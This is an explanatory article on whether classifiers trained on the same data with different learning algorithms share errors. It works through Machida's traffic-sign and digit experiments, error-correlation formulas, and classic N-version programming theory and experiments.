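# Same training data, different learning algorithms: do the resulting models fail independently enough to check one another?

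## What redundancy requires, and what changing the learning algorithm changes

Redundancy means using more than one component for the same task, so that the system can still work if one fails. In machine learning, this means giving two or more models the same job and comparing or combining their outputs. Engineers call this an N-version system, after N-version programming, a software technique from the 1970s. It protects against a mistake only if at least one model does not make it. The easiest way to get different models is to train them on the same examples with different learning algorithms, and the question is how much the mistakes of such models differ.

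Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, trained a convolutional neural network and a random forest on the same 4,591 photographs of Belgian traffic signs and tested both on 2,520 new ones. The network misclassified 130 of these and the forest 373. If the errors had been independent, the two models would have had about 19 misclassified photographs in common. They had about 114, and the forest was right on the other 16 that the network got wrong. The network missed three of the 45 stop signs in the test, and the forest missed the same three.

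### From examples to a model

Training data are examples paired with the right answers, such as a photograph labelled "stop". A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns those examples into a model, which then gives answers for new inputs. The term covers the type of model, the training objective (the score that training tries to improve) and the optimisation method used to improve it.

Training examples alone never determine what the answer to a new input should be. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that deduction alone can't establish any relationship between seen and unseen data, so every learning algorithm needs assumptions from elsewhere, which are called its inductive bias. Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, cites the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of this bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization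 over another" apart from agreement with the training examples.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with a simple example. When a polynomial with many terms is fitted to a few points on a straight line, many settings of its coefficients pass through every point but curve differently between them. Adding a penalty that grows with the order of each term makes training settle on the straight line, which the points alone did not determine. Similarly, two algorithms with different biases can fit the same photographs equally well and still disagree on the next one. This is the basic reason to expect that changing the algorithm will change the errors.

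The common algorithms make quite different assumptions. A decision tree is a series of if-then rules about features of the input, with each path ending in a fixed answer. *Decision Trees*, in the manual for the software library scikit-learn, describes the result as a piecewise constant approximation. A random forest grows many such trees, each on a random sample of the training data, and takes their majority vote. As a result, Ting notes, forests cannot extrapolate beyond the range of their training data. A support vector machine places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

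Neural networks pass the input through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can detect a pattern learned in one corner anywhere in the image. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary, in which early information tends to fade. A transformer computes relations between all pairs of elements at once, so it connects distant elements as directly as neighbours.

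The algorithms do differ in these ways, but the trained models may still behave alike. Convolutional networks are designed so that shifting an image simply shifts their response to it, apart from small numerical artefacts. Vision transformers have to learn this property, yet Wilson cites a finding that after training they can follow it even more closely than convolutional networks do.

### What can differ, and what stays fixed

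*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) orders the ways two image models can differ, from a new random start to new settings, a new architecture, a new training objective and finally new data. These categories overlap, since a new architecture usually needs new settings too. The list covers only neural networks, so changing the algorithm family is a further step, as is changing the sensor. Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* distinguishes "model diversity" from "input diversity", and its example of the latter is a car with two cameras at different angles.

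| What differs | Example | Two algorithms, one training set |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Other starting weights | May vary, but does not make a new algorithm |
| Settings | Learning rate, weight decay | May vary |
| Architecture | Convolutional network and vision transformer | Varies |
| Algorithm family | Neural network and random forest | Varies |
| Objective | Predicting human labels, or learning which images belong together | Varies |
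| Training data | Photographs from a separate collection | Fixed |
| Sensor | A second camera at another angle | Fixed |

"Fixed" refers to the common pool of examples. A random forest resamples that pool for each tree, but every tree still inherits the pool's labels and gaps.

N-version programming uses separately built programs that share one written specification. The programs can compensate for one another's bugs, but not for a mistake in the specification. A machine-learning model has no such document, but its training set serves much of the same purpose. Two models trained on the same data are therefore roughly like two programs written from the same specification.

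The obvious remedy would be to give each model its own data, and the main obstacle is cost. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, put human labelling of driving video at 5 to 90 minutes per frame, or about €0.78 to €22.50 at 2019 German wages. A team with a fixed number of labelled frames can give its models separate data only by dividing the frames among them, which leaves each model with less to learn from.

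Experiments show that giving each model less data reduces accuracy. Bagging, a classic way to vary the models in an ensemble, trains each one on a random sample drawn with replacement from the full dataset. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that bagging deprived each network of over a third of the distinct examples, and that the ensemble was less accurate than one whose networks differed only in their random start. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which made such ensembles a standard tool, accordingly trains every network on the entire dataset. The effect also appears in much simpler models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) fitted linear classifiers to the internal activations of language models. For one of the two types tested, halving the fitting data raised the error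 rate of the better classifier in each pair from 18.6% to 21.0% on average. This loss is modest, but it applies to every input, while the benefit gained in exchange applies only to some.

### Three uses of a second model

How much independence is enough depends on what the extra model is for. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes training, for example, a decision tree, a neural network and a rule-based system for one task and taking a majority vote on their outputs. Voting needs at least three models. Kim (2026) points out in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* that a vote between two can never beat the better model, because a majority requires both. With three models, the vote fails wherever two or more fail. If D is the average rate at which a pair fails together and F is the rate at which all three do, the vote's error rate is 3D − 2F.

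Machida shows that a three-way vote beats the best single model only when the inputs on which that model alone is wrong outnumber those on which it alone is right. Voting can therefore help even when errors are somewhat correlated, but it can do worse than a strong model if two weak partners often outvote it when it is right. Kim tested all 4,060 possible trios from 30 language models on a multiple-choice exam. In every trio, some member correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong, yet the vote beat the best member in only 404 trios.

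An alarm on disagreement needs only two models. When their outputs differ, the system can discard the result or alert a higher-level component, and Machida considers this the main use of diverse models. The requirement here is looser: the second model must be right on a useful share of the first one's errors. Independence would be welcome, but partial overlap still leaves some benefit. The price is needless alarms. The four possible outcomes in the road-sign test, worked out from Machida's percentages, show how steep it can be:

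| | Forest right | Forest wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | 2,131 | 259 |
| **Network wrong** | 16 | 114 |

Excluding photographs that both models misclassified, the forest would flag 16 of the network's errors and 259 signs that the network had classified correctly.

The most demanding use of redundancy is to test each model separately, multiply the two failure probabilities, and present the product as the failure probability of the pair. This is attractive because showing that two models are moderately reliable takes far less test data than showing that one system is extremely reliable. But the multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, and for rare failures even slight dependence matters.

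### The probability that both models fail

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and the second model are wrong on a randomly drawn input. For each model, define a variable that equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The error correlation ρ is the Pearson correlation between these two variables. Their covariance is the probability that both models are wrong minus p₁p₂, and ρ is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranging gives the joint failure probability:

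P(both wrong) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the rate of joint failure expected by chance, and the second is what correlation adds. The joint failure rate cannot exceed min(p₁, p₂), the error rate of the better model. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 0.5% of inputs. If their errors overlapped completely, both would fail on 5%, ten times as often, even though each model's accuracy would be the same.

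When both models have the same small error rate p, the formula shrinks to the approximation that Gottschalk and colleagues use:

P(both wrong) ≈ p² + ρp

Suppose each model fails once in a thousand inputs, so p = 0.001. If their errors are independent, both fail on the same input once in a million. With ρ = 0.5, the correlation adds about 0.0005 to that rate, so both fail about once in two thousand inputs. That is about 500 times the rate for independent errors, and only half the rate of a single model. Even ρ = 0.01, which most people would consider negligible, gives about eleven joint failures in a million instead of one. Multiplying the two failure rates is roughly right only when ρ is about as small as p.

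### Measuring the overlap

Error exposure matters most for an alarm. It is the share of one model's errors on which a second model is right, so that comparing the two could reveal them. For the first model's errors, it equals 1 − P(both wrong)/p₁. Gorbett and colleagues call it coverage and calculate it for the more accurate of the two models. In the road-sign test, it depends heavily on which model is checking the other. The forest is right on 16 of the network's 130 errors, or 12%, where independence would have given 85%. The network is right on 259 of the forest's 373 errors, or 69%.

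For two models with equal and small error rates, exposure is close to 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves about half the errors detectable. That may be enough for an alarm, even though the same correlation made the multiplication above invalid.

Raw disagreement is easier to count but harder to interpret, because it also depends on how accurate the models are. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with fully independent errors, still match on 90.5% of items, because they are both right on most of them. High agreement may therefore show only that both models are good. Kim notes that a pair's average error rate equals its joint failure rate plus half the rate at which exactly one model is wrong. At a fixed average accuracy, more disagreement therefore means fewer shared errors, but across pairs of unequal accuracy it may mean only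 that one pair is worse. For this reason, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, who count the images that only one of two models gets right, mostly used models between 74% and 78% accurate.

Correcting for chance removes part of the problem. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, which is Cohen's κ applied to the models' patterns of right and wrong answers. It takes the rate at which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the rate expected if their errors were independent, and divides by the largest possible excess, so 0 means independence and 1 means a perfect match. κ equals ρ when the models have equal error rates. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets κ as the probability that a second model copies the first one's response, if it otherwise answers at random with the same accuracy.

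When accuracies differ, both statistics have a maximum below 1, so a value that looks moderate can mean almost total overlap. The road-sign counts give a ρ of about 0.48, but with error rates of 5% and 15%, ρ could not have exceeded about 0.56.

A lower correlation also does not always mean fewer shared errors, a point Gorbett and colleagues stress. For example, a designer might have a model that is wrong 5% of the time and two candidates to check it. If the first candidate is also wrong 5% of the time and its error correlation with the model is ρ = 0.5, the two fail together on about 2.6% of inputs. If the second has a lower correlation, ρ = 0.4, but is wrong 20% of the time, it fails together with the model on about 4.5% of inputs, so choosing by correlation alone would select the checker that shares more errors with the model.

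None of these measures records whether two models give the same wrong answer. If one model takes a stop sign for a speed limit and the other takes it for a no-entry sign, the photograph counts as a shared error, but comparing their outputs would still raise an alarm. An identical wrong answer would raise no alarm, and it would win a three-way vote. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers are always identical. Machida's test had 62 types of sign, and the published counts record only whether each model erred. The models may therefore have given different wrong answers on some of the 114 photographs that both got wrong, in which case an alarm would have caught more of the network's errors than the 12% exposure suggests.

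## Probability theory: why separately built versions fail together

Separately written versions of ordinary software also share more errors than independence would predict, as in the road-sign test, even though they have no training data in common. N-version programming was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because of its cost. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap that people have started experimenting with many versions of one specification. The original case for the technique rested on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently, so that engineers could multiply their failure rates.

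### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

The best-known test of that assumption is in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine each wrote their own version of a small anti-missile program. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any textbook but were not allowed to discuss the project with one another.

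Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The sets differed because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two cases, eight of the 27 failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

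The published counts also show that the average program failed on about 702 cases in a million, and the average pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on only 0.4. Adding a second version therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 50, but multiplying the two programs' failure rates would have underestimated their joint failure rate by a factor of about 36. The formula for joint failure shows that a correlation of only ρ ≈ 0.018 is enough to produce 13 shared failures in a million cases between two programs that each fail on 702.

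Pairs varied widely around that average. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of them. Many other pairs had no failures in common.

Shared misconceptions explain part of this, but they did not always produce shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong at limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. Other programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and checked for only one of the two. One version failed 231 times for this reason, and another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first also failed. Only overlap in the failures matters for redundancy,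 and reading the code for similar mistakes would not have shown which misconception led to more of it.

### The dispute, and a larger sample

Knight and Leveson anticipated several objections. Their programmers were students, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer among them shared several faults with other versions. Similar schooling didn't explain the result either, since the shared faults they analysed all involved programs from both universities. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, so the result applies to small critical components, not whole systems. Knight and Leveson also said that the result might not extend to other applications and did not show N-version programming to be useless.

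Some proponents of the technique still attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The two sides had less to disagree about than their tone suggests, because a technique can be useful without producing independent failures. Knight and Leveson later analyzed the same programs and found that a majority vote among three versions was 20 to 50 times as reliable as a single version (cited in van der Meulen, 2008, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*).

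The objection that one specification and 27 programs prove little in general was harder to answer. The data eventually came from the Online Judge, a website that publishes programming problems and automatically marks solutions sent in from all over the world. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs for one of these problems and then 89,402 programs for 60 of them. For each problem, van der Meulen kept only each programmer's first attempt and usually ran it on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs. He then removed the worst programs step by step and calculated at each step how much more reliable a randomly drawn pair was than a single program.

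Pairs of unreliable programs failed almost independently, but pairs of reliable programs failed together only about a hundred times less often than one program failed alone. That gain is large, but independent failures would give a gain of 1/p, where p is the probability that one program fails. For programs that fail on one input in ten thousand, that would be a factor of ten thousand. Van der Meulen attributes the shortfall to the remaining faults becoming more correlated as the programs improve. On one simple problem, 8,069 wrong first attempts fell into 1,012 groups with different sets of failures, but only a few groups were common, and a few bugs accounted for most of the pattern.

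Changing the programming language while keeping the specification the same is roughly analogous to changing the learning algorithm while keeping the training data the same. In these data, pairing programs in C, C++ and Pascal brought only a small extra gain. Van der Meulen found only one striking difference between the languages: Pascal programmers almost never got counting loops wrong, while C and C++ programmers got them wrong in many ways. Changing the language evidently removes mistakes that come from the language but not those that come from the problem. However, these three languages are much more alike than a neural network and a random forest are.

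### Why independent work produces dependent failures

The programmers in these experiments worked separately, so copying cannot explain why their programs failed together. In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) traced the cause to the inputs.

They treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that one development method could produce, each with its own probability. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. It might be near zero for an ordinary input and 0.1 for a hard one.

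Now draw two programs independently. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². At this point the failures are still independent. But a system in use receives inputs at random, and its joint failure rate is the average of θ(X)² over a random input X. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

P(both wrong) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

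The first term is the product that independence would give. The variance is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. If difficulty varies at all, the average pair fails together more often than it would under independence, however strictly the programmers were kept apart. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

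Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins that come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin shows tails half the time. Both show tails on 26% of joint tosses (½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26), instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

The effect is slight for coins and very large for rare failures. In one hypothetical population of programs from the memorandum, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and even the hardest input causes only one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A pair drawn from this population fails together on about six inputs in a million, roughly 145 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need seventeen versions to fail less than once in a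 billion inputs, instead of the five that independence would suggest. On inputs that most of the population gets wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

These results are averages over the pairs of models a method might produce. A particular pair can share no failures even if the average pair shares many. For one trained network and one trained forest, the theory gives an expected overlap, but only testing those two models can show how much their failures overlap.

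### Two methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same method. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If method A has the difficulty function θA and method B has θB, the same reasoning gives:

P(both wrong) = E[θA(X)]·E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X))

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are harder than average for one method tend to be easier than average for the other. Suppose half of all inputs are of kind 1 and half are of kind 2. Method A fails on 2% of kind 1 and never on kind 2, and method B does the reverse. Each fails on 1% of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 10,000, but they never fail on the same input. If B had the same failure rates as A on each kind, both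 would fail on two inputs in 10,000.

The strongest theoretical argument for changing the learning algorithm is that two models from different algorithms can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Two models from the same algorithm cannot be expected to do this.

Littlewood and Miller proved a more modest result that is easier to rely on. If two A versions fail together as often as two B versions do, then a pair with one of each fails together no more often, on average. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the mixed pair's joint failure rate cannot exceed the geometric mean of the rates of the two same-type pairs. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, showed that this still holds when something random affects both developments, which in machine learning could be a shared dataset.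 The guarantee requires the two same-type pairs to be equally reliable. If two networks fail together on 1% of inputs and two forests on 9%, a network and a forest could fail together on as many as 3%, which is worse than using two networks.

In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) applied Littlewood and Miller's model to neural networks. They list three conditions under which different design choices reduce common failures: the choices are logically unrelated, failures under each choice have different causes, and neither choice is superior. Their experiment shows how easily the last condition can fail. They formed all 364 possible trios from 14 image models of various architectures and combined each trio's outputs by majority vote. The vast majority of trios were less accurate than their best member.

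Their summary of the theory is too optimistic in saying that methods with different difficulty functions will produce negatively correlated failures because the covariance can be negative. The covariance can also be positive, and Salako and Strigini warn that a difference between two methods does not by itself justify expecting an especially low joint failure rate.

The covariance is likely to be positive in practice because most inputs are easy for any competent model. Suppose that all errors of both methods fall within a fraction h of inputs, and that the two difficulty functions are uncorrelated within that fraction. The joint failure rate is then E[θA]·E[θB]/h. If a tenth of inputs are hard, the two methods fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, even though they share no particular weakness. The difficulty functions would have to be negatively correlated within the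 hard tenth to bring the joint failure rate down to E[θA]·E[θB].

The road-sign test is consistent with this explanation. The two models would be expected to share about 114 errors, as they did, if all their errors fell at random within the same 17% or so of the photographs. The counts alone cannot establish whether this happened, but they can be explained without any deeper similarity between the models.

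### The training set as a common influence

In machine learning, a training run takes the place of the programmer. Let θA(x, D) be the probability that algorithm A, trained on dataset D with a random seed, produces a model that is wrong on x. Some algorithms involve no randomness. For example, a standard support vector machine trained twice on the same data with the same settings gives the same model, so its θA(x, D) is always 0 or 1 and a second copy is useless as a check.

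Let θA(x) be the average of θA(x, D) over all the datasets that the same collection process might have produced, and define θB in the same way. If each model has its own independently collected dataset, both fail on x with probability θA(x)·θB(x). If they share one dataset, the probabilities have to be multiplied first and averaged afterwards:

E over D of [θA(x, D)·θB(x, D)] = θA(x)·θB(x) + Cov over D of (θA(x, D), θB(x, D))

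Averaging over random inputs then gives the full result, which is an application of the law of total covariance:

P(both wrong) = E[θA(X)]·E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)) + E over X of [Cov over D of (θA(X, D), θB(X, D))]

The sum consists of a chance term, a difficulty term and a data term. Sharing a dataset adds the data term, so with separate datasets only the chance and difficulty terms remain, as in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

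Salako and Strigini derived this formula for any random influence on two software projects, such as a correction to the specification or a change of deadline. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, had earlier found the same extra term for two programs debugged with the same set of tests, and suggested that the approach would work for any kind of commonality. Neither paper discusses training data. The formula also applies when the two share a dataset instead of tests, provided the training runs are otherwise independent. They would not be if, for example, both models started from the same pretrained network.

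For two models from one algorithm, the data term is an average of variances, so sharing a dataset can never reduce the expected rate of joint failure. For two different algorithms, the data term could in principle be negative, if the datasets that made an input hard for one tended to make it easy for the other. Popov and Littlewood could not say how realistic this was for software tests. Salako and Strigini showed that the covariance cannot be negative if a change in the common influence always moves both difficulty functions in the same direction. More or cleaner examples of some kind of input normally help both algorithms with that kind, so it is safer to assume that the data term is positive.

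Removing the data term without making either model less accurate requires a second dataset of the same size and quality as the first, because splitting the first in half would leave each model with less data.

When a team already has its dataset, D is fixed and the data term can no longer be seen separately. Its effect becomes part of how θA(x, D) and θB(x, D) rise and fall together across inputs. A correlation measured on models trained on one dataset therefore cannot show whether they fail together because of that data or because the inputs would be hard with any data. Telling these apart requires training on several datasets.

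### What a new algorithm can alter

Four causes of error correspond to different parts of the formula. Rosales and colleagues cover most of them. They attribute a network's design choices to its architecture, data and optimisation method, and the variety among separately trained copies to randomness such as the seed. Ambiguity in the input is a further cause, since no training choice removes it.

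| Cause of error | Example | Can a new algorithm alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | Snow hides the part of a sign that matters | No |
| Gap or mistake in the data | No night-time photographs, or signs with wrong labels | Sometimes |
| Inductive bias | A forest cannot continue a trend beyond its training data | Yes |
| Random seed | An unlucky starting point for training | Yes, but so can a new seed |

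Shared errors are hardest to remove when the input is ambiguous. Suppose that 60% of signs that look a certain way under snow are stop signs and 40% are something else. Two good models will both answer "stop", since that is the best possible guess. They will both be wrong 40% of the time, whereas models with independent errors would both be wrong 16% of the time. Better training can't help because the picture doesn't show which sign it is, but a second camera at another angle might.

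Where the training data has gaps, neither model has seen the relevant examples, so each model's predictions depend on its algorithm's inductive bias. A linear model, for example, continues a trend where a forest stays constant, and sometimes one of these predictions will be right. Scattered labeling errors can also make the models fail on different examples, because an algorithm that fits every example closely may reproduce a few wrong labels that a smoother one ignores. But if all signs of one type carry the same wrong label, a model that learned its task well will repeat the mistake, whichever algorithm trained it.

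Inductive bias is the cause of shared failure that a new algorithm directly addresses. But the second algorithm has its own weaknesses, so it helps only to the extent that they differ from the first algorithm's.

Two networks trained with different seeds already disagree on some inputs, so the change of algorithm explains only part of the disagreement between a network and a forest. The proper baseline pairs the original model with a second model of the same type, trained on the same data with a new seed if the algorithm uses one. The new algorithm's contribution is the mixed pair's gain over that baseline.

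### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of inputs are of an unusual kind, and that a dataset fails to cover this kind with probability 0.3. Models trained with either algorithm fail on every input of this kind if their training data do not cover it, and they never fail otherwise. Each model is then wrong on 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of inputs on average across datasets.

If the errors were independent, both models would fail on 0.03² = 0.09% of inputs. With separate datasets, both fail only when the input is unusual and both datasets have a gap there, which happens for 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.9% of inputs. With one shared dataset, a single gap is enough, so the rate is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. The second model then fails on exactly the same inputs as the first, so it adds nothing as a check. Of the 3%, chance accounts for 0.09 percentage points, the difficulty term for 0.81 and the data term for 2.1.

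If a team trains its models on one shared dataset, there is a 0.7 probability that the dataset covers the unusual inputs and the models never fail, and a 0.3 probability that they fail together on 10% of all inputs. The joint failure rate of 3% is an average over these two outcomes, so no such team would see it.

Now suppose the two algorithms have different inductive biases that make them fail on partly different inputs. The unusual kind of input makes up a larger share of the total than before, but each algorithm still guesses part of it correctly when the training data do not cover it. Without coverage, each algorithm fails on 10% of all inputs, so the individual error rates stay at 3%. When both lack coverage, only a share s of one algorithm's failures are also failures of the other. The joint failure rate is then 0.9% × s with separate datasets and 3% × s with a shared one.

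| Share of failures in common (s) | Separate datasets | One shared dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.27% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 0.027% | 0.09% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, when s = 30%, a new algorithm moves 70% of the failures elsewhere, and two different algorithms trained on one dataset fail together as rarely as two identical ones trained on separate datasets. For two models that share a dataset to fail together as rarely as independent models would, the new algorithm would have to move 97% of the failures. If it moved all of them, the two models would never fail together, even though they share a dataset.

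A team that can afford a second dataset could also merge it with the first and train both models on everything. Popov and Littlewood considered the same choice for software tests and pointed out that if tests are expensive to write and cheap to run, running all of them on both programs may be better, even though this makes the programs more alike.

The numbers above illustrate this for gaps. The merged data miss the unusual inputs only if both datasets do, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09. Two models with the same weaknesses, trained on the merged data, then fail together on 0.9% of inputs, as often as with separate datasets. But each model's own error rate falls from 3% to 0.9%. Although their errors overlap completely, they are the better pair, because the system has no more undetected failures and far fewer disagreements to deal with.

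Merging can have the opposite effect when the data contain mistakes. Suppose that each dataset independently has a 0.3 probability of containing wrong labels for the unusual 10% of inputs, and that wrong labels in either dataset are enough to make a model trained on the merged data fail on those inputs. The merged data are then faulty with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so both models fail on 5.1% of inputs on average, compared with 0.9% if each were trained on its own dataset.

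## Trees, support vector machines and neural networks trained on the same examples

The road-sign test is one of two experiments in which Machida changed the algorithm family and kept the training images the same. The other used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Machida trained a convolutional network, a random forest and a support vector machine on the same 60,000 digits and tested them on 10,000 new ones. Machida digitized the pixel values for the support vector machine, so its inputs differed slightly from the other two models'.

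The network misread 109 digits, the forest 293 and the support vector machine 296. Machida's published percentages for pairs and for the trio give the full breakdown:

| Models that were wrong | Digits |
|---|---|
| None | 9,561 |
| Network only | 20 |
| Forest only | 107 |
| Support vector machine only | 119 |
| Network and forest | 16 |
| Network and support vector machine | 7 |
| Forest and support vector machine | 104 |
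| All three | 66 |

The network and the forest were both wrong on the same 82 digits, including 66 that all three models got wrong. If the errors were independent, the network and the forest would have shared about 3 (0.0109 × 0.0293 × 10,000 ≈ 3.2), and all three models would almost never have failed on the same digit.

The formula for joint failure then gives an error correlation of ρ = (0.0082 − 0.0003) / (0.104 × 0.169) ≈ 0.45. With error rates this unequal, the highest possible ρ is about 0.60.

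The forest was right on 27 of the network's 109 errors, an error exposure of 25%. If the two models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 97%. The support vector machine was right on 36 of the errors, and at least one of the two checkers was right on 43. Because there are only 109 errors, the 25% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, but that is far too little to explain the gap from 97%.

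### What an alarm would catch

If the system compared the network with the forest, it would raise an alarm on at least 238 digits, because exactly one of the two is wrong on that many. The network misreads 27 of these digits and reads the other 211 correctly, so 211 of the alarms would be false. Both models are wrong on another 82 digits, and the system would also raise an alarm wherever they chose different wrong digits. Machida didn't count those cases, so the total could be anywhere from 238 to 320.

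This check raises about eight needless alarms for each error it catches, compared with sixteen on the road signs. If a person reviewed the 238 flagged digits and corrected every error among them, the system's error rate would fall from 1.09% to 0.82%. Adding the support vector machine as a second checker would catch another 16 of the network's errors but raise another 119 needless alarms.

Machida summarises the same trade-off with coverage, the share of inputs that at least one model gets right, and certainty, the share that all of them get right. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) extends both measures to systems that detect objects in images.

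### Why the vote did worse than the network

A majority vote among the three models fails on 193 digits, more than the 109 that the network alone gets wrong. If the models' errors were independent, the vote would have failed on about 15.

The vote made more errors than the network alone, mainly because the forest and the support vector machine were both wrong on 170 digits, more than the network got wrong. With two of the three models wrong, the right answer could not win a majority, so the vote would have failed on those 170 digits even if the network had been perfect.

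In the table, the vote corrects the network only on the 20 digits that only the network got wrong, and it overrules or blocks the network on the 104 that only the network got right. The error count therefore goes from 109 to 109 − 20 + 104 = 193. If the models' errors were independent, the vote would have made about 103 corrections and lost only 9 correct answers. Correlation hurts the vote in both ways, because the other models can correct fewer of the network's errors and have more errors in common.

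Some of the 104 losses may be avoidable. If the forest and the support vector machine gave different wrong digits, all three outputs differed, and a rule that uses the network's answer in such cases would have been right. Machida counts every such case as a failure.

Another remedy is to give the better model more weight. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies weighted voting to road signs. With only three models, however, fixed weights leave little room for improvement. If the network outweighs the other two combined, they never affect the result. Otherwise, any two models outweigh the third, and the result is the same as a majority vote except when all three give different answers. To do better, the weights have to change with the input, for instance with the type of sign or each model's confidence.

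When errors are correlated, a majority vote can have a higher error rate than its average member, though never more than twice as high, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). On the digits, the average member made 233 errors and the vote made 40 fewer. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) introduces a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the improvement from voting divided by the improvement expected if errors were independent. Here the expected improvement was 218 errors, so redundancy effectiveness is 18%. It is positive even though the network alone would have done better than the vote, because the measure compares the vote with the average member.

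The road sign results show the same pattern. The support vector machine misclassified 294 photographs, and all three models failed together on 86. The vote would have failed on 230, compared with 130 for the network alone and about 73 if the models had failed independently. The forest and the support vector machine were both wrong on 195 of those 230.

### Three neural networks shared fewer errors than three algorithm families

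Machida repeated both tests with three neural networks: the original one, a fully connected network without convolutional layers, and a deeper convolutional network. These three shared fewer errors than the three families did, so a bigger change of algorithm does not always make errors more independent. All three networks were wrong together on 29 digits, compared with 66 for the families, and on 64 road signs, compared with 86.

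The networks were also more accurate, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A checker that makes more errors will tend to repeat more of the network's, even if its weaknesses are quite different. The digit results, recalculated for each possible partner of the original network, show how far the answer depends on the measure:

| Partner | Its errors | Errors shared with the network | Error exposure | ρ | Shared errors as a multiple of chance |
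|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 293 | 82 | 25% | 0.45 | 26 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 | 33% | 0.40 | 23 |
| Fully connected network | 155 | 56 | 49% | 0.42 | 33 |
| Deeper convolutional network | 89 | 46 | 58% | 0.46 | 47 |
| Same network, shifted image | 393 | 70 | 36% | 0.33 | 16 |

The other networks are much better checkers than the other families when measured by error exposure, and the two groups are nearly equal when measured by correlation. The other families look more independent when measured by the multiple of chance, but that measure favours weak partners because their highest possible multiple is lower. Even with complete overlap, the forest's multiple could not have exceeded 34, compared with 92 for the deeper network.

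A designer choosing among these models should go by exposure and needless alarms, and would therefore pick the deeper network. But the algorithm family and the accuracy changed together, so this result doesn't show that changing the family is useless. A fair test would compare partners with the same error rate.

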